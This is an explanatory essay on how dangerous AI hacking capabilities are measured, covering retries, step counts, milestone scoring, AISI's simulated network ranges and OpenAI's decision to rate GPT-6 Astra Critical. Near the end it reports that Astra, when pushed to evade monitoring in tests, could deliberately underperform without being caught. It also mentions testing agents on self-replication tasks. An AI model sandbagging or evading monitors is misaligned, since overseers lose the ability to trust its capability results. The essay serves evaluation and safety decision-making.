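Retries can greatly increase a model's chance of finishing a task. Suppose a model has 90% reliability on each step of a 20-step task. If it notices each failure and gets one more independent try at that step, its reliability per step rises to 99% and its chance of finishing the task rises from 12% to 82%, with no improvement in the model. A test that forbids retries could therefore put a model well below a threshold that it would pass if a user let it retry. The stricter test may be fairer when there is an alert defender, since a failed step can reveal the attack.

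The step count works less well if one step is much harder than the others. Suppose 19 steps are certain to succeed and one has a 12% chance. The task succeeds 12% of the time wherever the hard step falls, but the average number of completed steps is 19.1 if that step comes last and 2.4 if it comes first. A high count may mean that a model is nearly dependable, or that it has reached an obstacle it can't get past.

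### The UK's simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has used both measures on simulated company networks, called cyber ranges. The first range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take people an estimated 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first full completion by any model, in April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview finished the range in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

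The difference of six steps looks small next to the change from no completions to three. If every step were equally hard, as in the 20-step example, averages of 16 and 22 steps would imply completion rates of about 22% and 46%. The actual rates were lower, at zero and 30%. Chance could explain both gaps, but they also fit a network in which a few steps are much harder than the rest.

AISI's other network at the time, Cooling Tower, simulated an industrial site. Mythos Preview did not complete it, but AISI cautioned that this didn't show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it got stuck in the ordinary office computing part and never reached the rest. A later version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

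Both networks were easier targets than most real ones because they had no active defenders and few defensive tools. AISI concluded in April that such ranges would soon be too easy to distinguish the best models from one another, and built harder ones. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from the hardest of these, which has stronger security and no attack route planted by its builders.

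| Model | Network | Full completions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

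*OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra has only 11 runs because an unrelated fault stopped its twelfth. The headline could mislead, since the "12 tests" were 12 runs on one network, Zero Energy. They show that GPT-6.2 Astra can compromise that network reliably, with a success rate of at least 78% at the usual confidence level, but they provide much less evidence about other networks. The five hours in the headline of *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) is about a third of the median run's 15.4 hours.

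Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, lists the test conditions, most of which made the task easier than a real attack:

- The models' safeguards were off.
- The network had automated protection on its computers, but no person or AI was responding to alarms.
- AISI had turned off one Windows security feature because it didn't work well in the simulation.
- The software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards.
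- The network was small, with no real users and no cloud services, and the goal was narrow.
- A configuration error gave the models better access at the start than AISI had intended.

Turning safeguards off is right for a threshold decision, because the threshold concerns what the model can do, but it makes the result a poor guide to what the public could get from the released product. The configuration error is more serious. It let the models skip an early stage, so strictly they solved an easier version of the test AISI had designed, and repeating the run 12 times doesn't correct for that. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures suggest that the easier version was still hard.

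AISI noted that better software around the models, a bigger budget or a human helper could improve the results. It didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker, though misuse is more likely to take that form.

Completions alone gave almost no warning on Zero Energy. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. A step count might have shown Sol getting closer, but steps are hard to count on this range. AISI made it more realistic by not planning a route through the network, so nobody knows in advance what the steps are.

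### Credit for milestones and credit for hard tasks

When a model rarely completes a whole task, testers can divide the task into milestones, start the model at each one as if it had completed the earlier ones, and multiply the success rates to estimate its chance of finishing. Google DeepMind popularised this method. In 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues there tested whether AI agents could do the tasks needed to spread copies of themselves, and divided those tasks into milestones.

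Suppose a task has four stages and a model has an 18% chance of passing each. It would finish the task about once in a thousand attempts, so 100 full attempts would most likely produce no successes. Testing each stage 100 times would produce about 18 successes per stage, enough for a rough estimate of the success rate on the whole task. The stage results also show which stage most limits the model.

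Axel Højmark and colleagues analysed the method later in 2024 and found that it underestimated the true success rate on many realistic tasks. Multiplying the stages' success rates assumes that the model follows the testers' route, but a capable model may find another. In a safety test, underestimating a model's capability is worse than overestimating it.

Cybench instead ranks its hacking exercises by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one in the original competition, from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. When Cybench came out in 2024, the models tested could solve, without guidance, only exercises that had taken those teams 11 minutes or less. This time limit is easier to interpret than a percentage, and readers can track it as it rises. By the end of 2025 the best model scored 82%, which left little room to measure further progress.

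Milestones show how far a model got on a task it didn't finish, while Cybench's ranking shows the hardest task it can finish. A model that comes close on every ten-hour exercise but completes none gets no credit for them in Cybench's main score. The ranking is also based on how long tasks took people, which often doesn't match how hard individual items are for models.

AISI reports results on its single-skill hacking exercises in four tiers, from non-expert to expert. No model could complete an expert exercise before April 2025, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. This rise is a clearer warning than an average over all four tiers would have been, because scores on the lower tiers had been rising for years.

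OpenAI's system card includes scoring with and without partial credit for one skill, turning a known software flaw into a working attack. ExploitBench has 41 flaws and awards up to 16 marks for progress on each, with full marks for complete success. ExploitGym has 869 challenges and gives no marks for partial progress.

Partial credit makes an ExploitBench score hard to use for a threshold. A model that earns 8 of the 16 marks on every flaw but never completes an attack scores 50%. One that completes attacks on 20 flaws and gets nowhere with the other 21 scores 49%. Anyone deciding whether a model is dangerous would worry far more about the second model. ExploitBench also combines the marks from five attempts, so a model can score 8 on a flaw without earning all 8 marks in any single attempt.

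GPT-6 Astra got its perfect ExploitBench score even at the lowest effort tested, while noze's blog post reports that it scored 42.4% on ExploitGym. The benchmarks differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to partial credit, which also can't raise a score that is already full. OpenAI suspects that familiarity with old flaws inflated the ExploitBench result. On one item, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given but completed the attack with another it recalled. ExploitGym would have rejected this, because it checks that the model used the intended flaw.

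The better rule depends on the question. An attacker can use any flaw that works. But an attack that relies on a remembered flaw will fail on any system where the fix is installed, so its success is weak evidence that the model can find a way into a well-maintained system.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

OpenAI acted on partial evidence in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 7 August, said that Astra's preliminary test results were strong enough that the company "cannot rule out" Critical capability. OpenAI tightened security, extended monitoring to all use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work that didn't meet the new rules. On 1 September, it concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

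The strongest reason to act on partial success is that the remaining work can go quickly. In OpenAI's browser test, Astra took 29 hours to produce a working attack. Experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of its normal protections, so Astra had solved only a weaker version of the item. When OpenAI asked it to adapt the attack to the official release, it succeeded in another 12 hours, so a policy of waiting for the full result would have postponed action by only half a day.

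Waiting for full completions on an outside test can take much longer. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, and 89 days later AISI reported that the model had succeeded on Zero Energy. The delay did little harm in this case because OpenAI had already rated the model Critical.

The costs of the two possible mistakes are also unequal. Let q be the probability that a model is above a threshold, C the cost of applying safeguards it doesn't need, and L the loss from leaving them off when it does need them. Applying them is the better choice if

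$$qL > (1-q)C, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > \frac{C}{C+L}.$$

If the loss L would be 19 times the cost C, a developer should act once the probability passes 5%. This threshold depends on the ratio of L to C, and nobody knows either precisely, so the formula is mostly useful for identifying what people on each side need to argue about. Those who want to wait must think safeguards are expensive, the harm would be limited, or partial progress is poor evidence of danger.

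*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the added computing cost of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. OpenAI also expected its checks to interrupt some legitimate work, including network defense. A false alarm can make everyone less safe if it cuts defenders off from a model while attackers can get an equally capable one elsewhere.

Partial progress can also be poor evidence of a dangerous capability, as the example with one hard step shows. Testers who treat every rise in the step count as an alarm will get many false alarms. Suppose they test 20 models, two of which are dangerous, and the alarm goes off for both of those and for a quarter of the others. Four or five of the six or seven alarms will be false. After a few false alarms, people inside the company may start to ignore alarms altogether. It's also hard to learn from past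 alarms. If safeguards are in place and no disaster follows, nobody can tell whether the alarm was false or the safeguards worked.

Full completions are much harder to dispute than partial successes, and developers can still get most of the benefit of early warning by matching their response to the evidence. A rising step count could justify running more tests and tightening access to the model, which take fairly little effort and are easy to undo. Delaying a release would require a full completion, or a serious effort that failed to rule one out. OpenAI's response in August roughly followed this approach, though it also paused some work before reaching a conclusion.

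A serious effort requires many attempts. Ten failures don't rule out a success rate of 26%, and showing that the rate is below 5% takes 59 failures in a row. If each run cost $429, the median for GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy, 59 runs would cost about $25,000. A developer can afford that, and so can many criminals. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median of $168 per run, a task the model completes only once in 100 attempts would cost about $17,000 per success.

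The budget for each run matters as much as the number of runs. AISI stopped its April runs at 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write), when Mythos Preview was still improving, and expected it to do better with more. Failing to complete a task within that limit therefore doesn't show that the model can't complete it. A low score is also evidence of inability only if the model was trying. In tests where OpenAI pushed Astra to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform without being caught, so a low score from such a model is weaker evidence than the same score used to be.

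Saturated tests create the opposite problem. OpenAI dropped two of its older hacking tests because its models had reached the top scores. Such a test can still show that a model is above the level it measures, but not how close the model is to the next threshold. A developer with no harder test ready must either guess or treat the model as having reached that threshold.

Ratings can change quickly even when models have not reached the maximum score on a test. In September, GPT-6 Astra fixed 32 of 41 real bugs (78%) from OpenAI's own research experiments. OpenAI placed this result below its threshold for High capability in AI self-improvement. It released GPT-6.2 Astra 11 weeks later and rated it High in that category, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests that counted towards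 each rating from those it included only for information, so readers can at least see which results the decision was meant to rest on.
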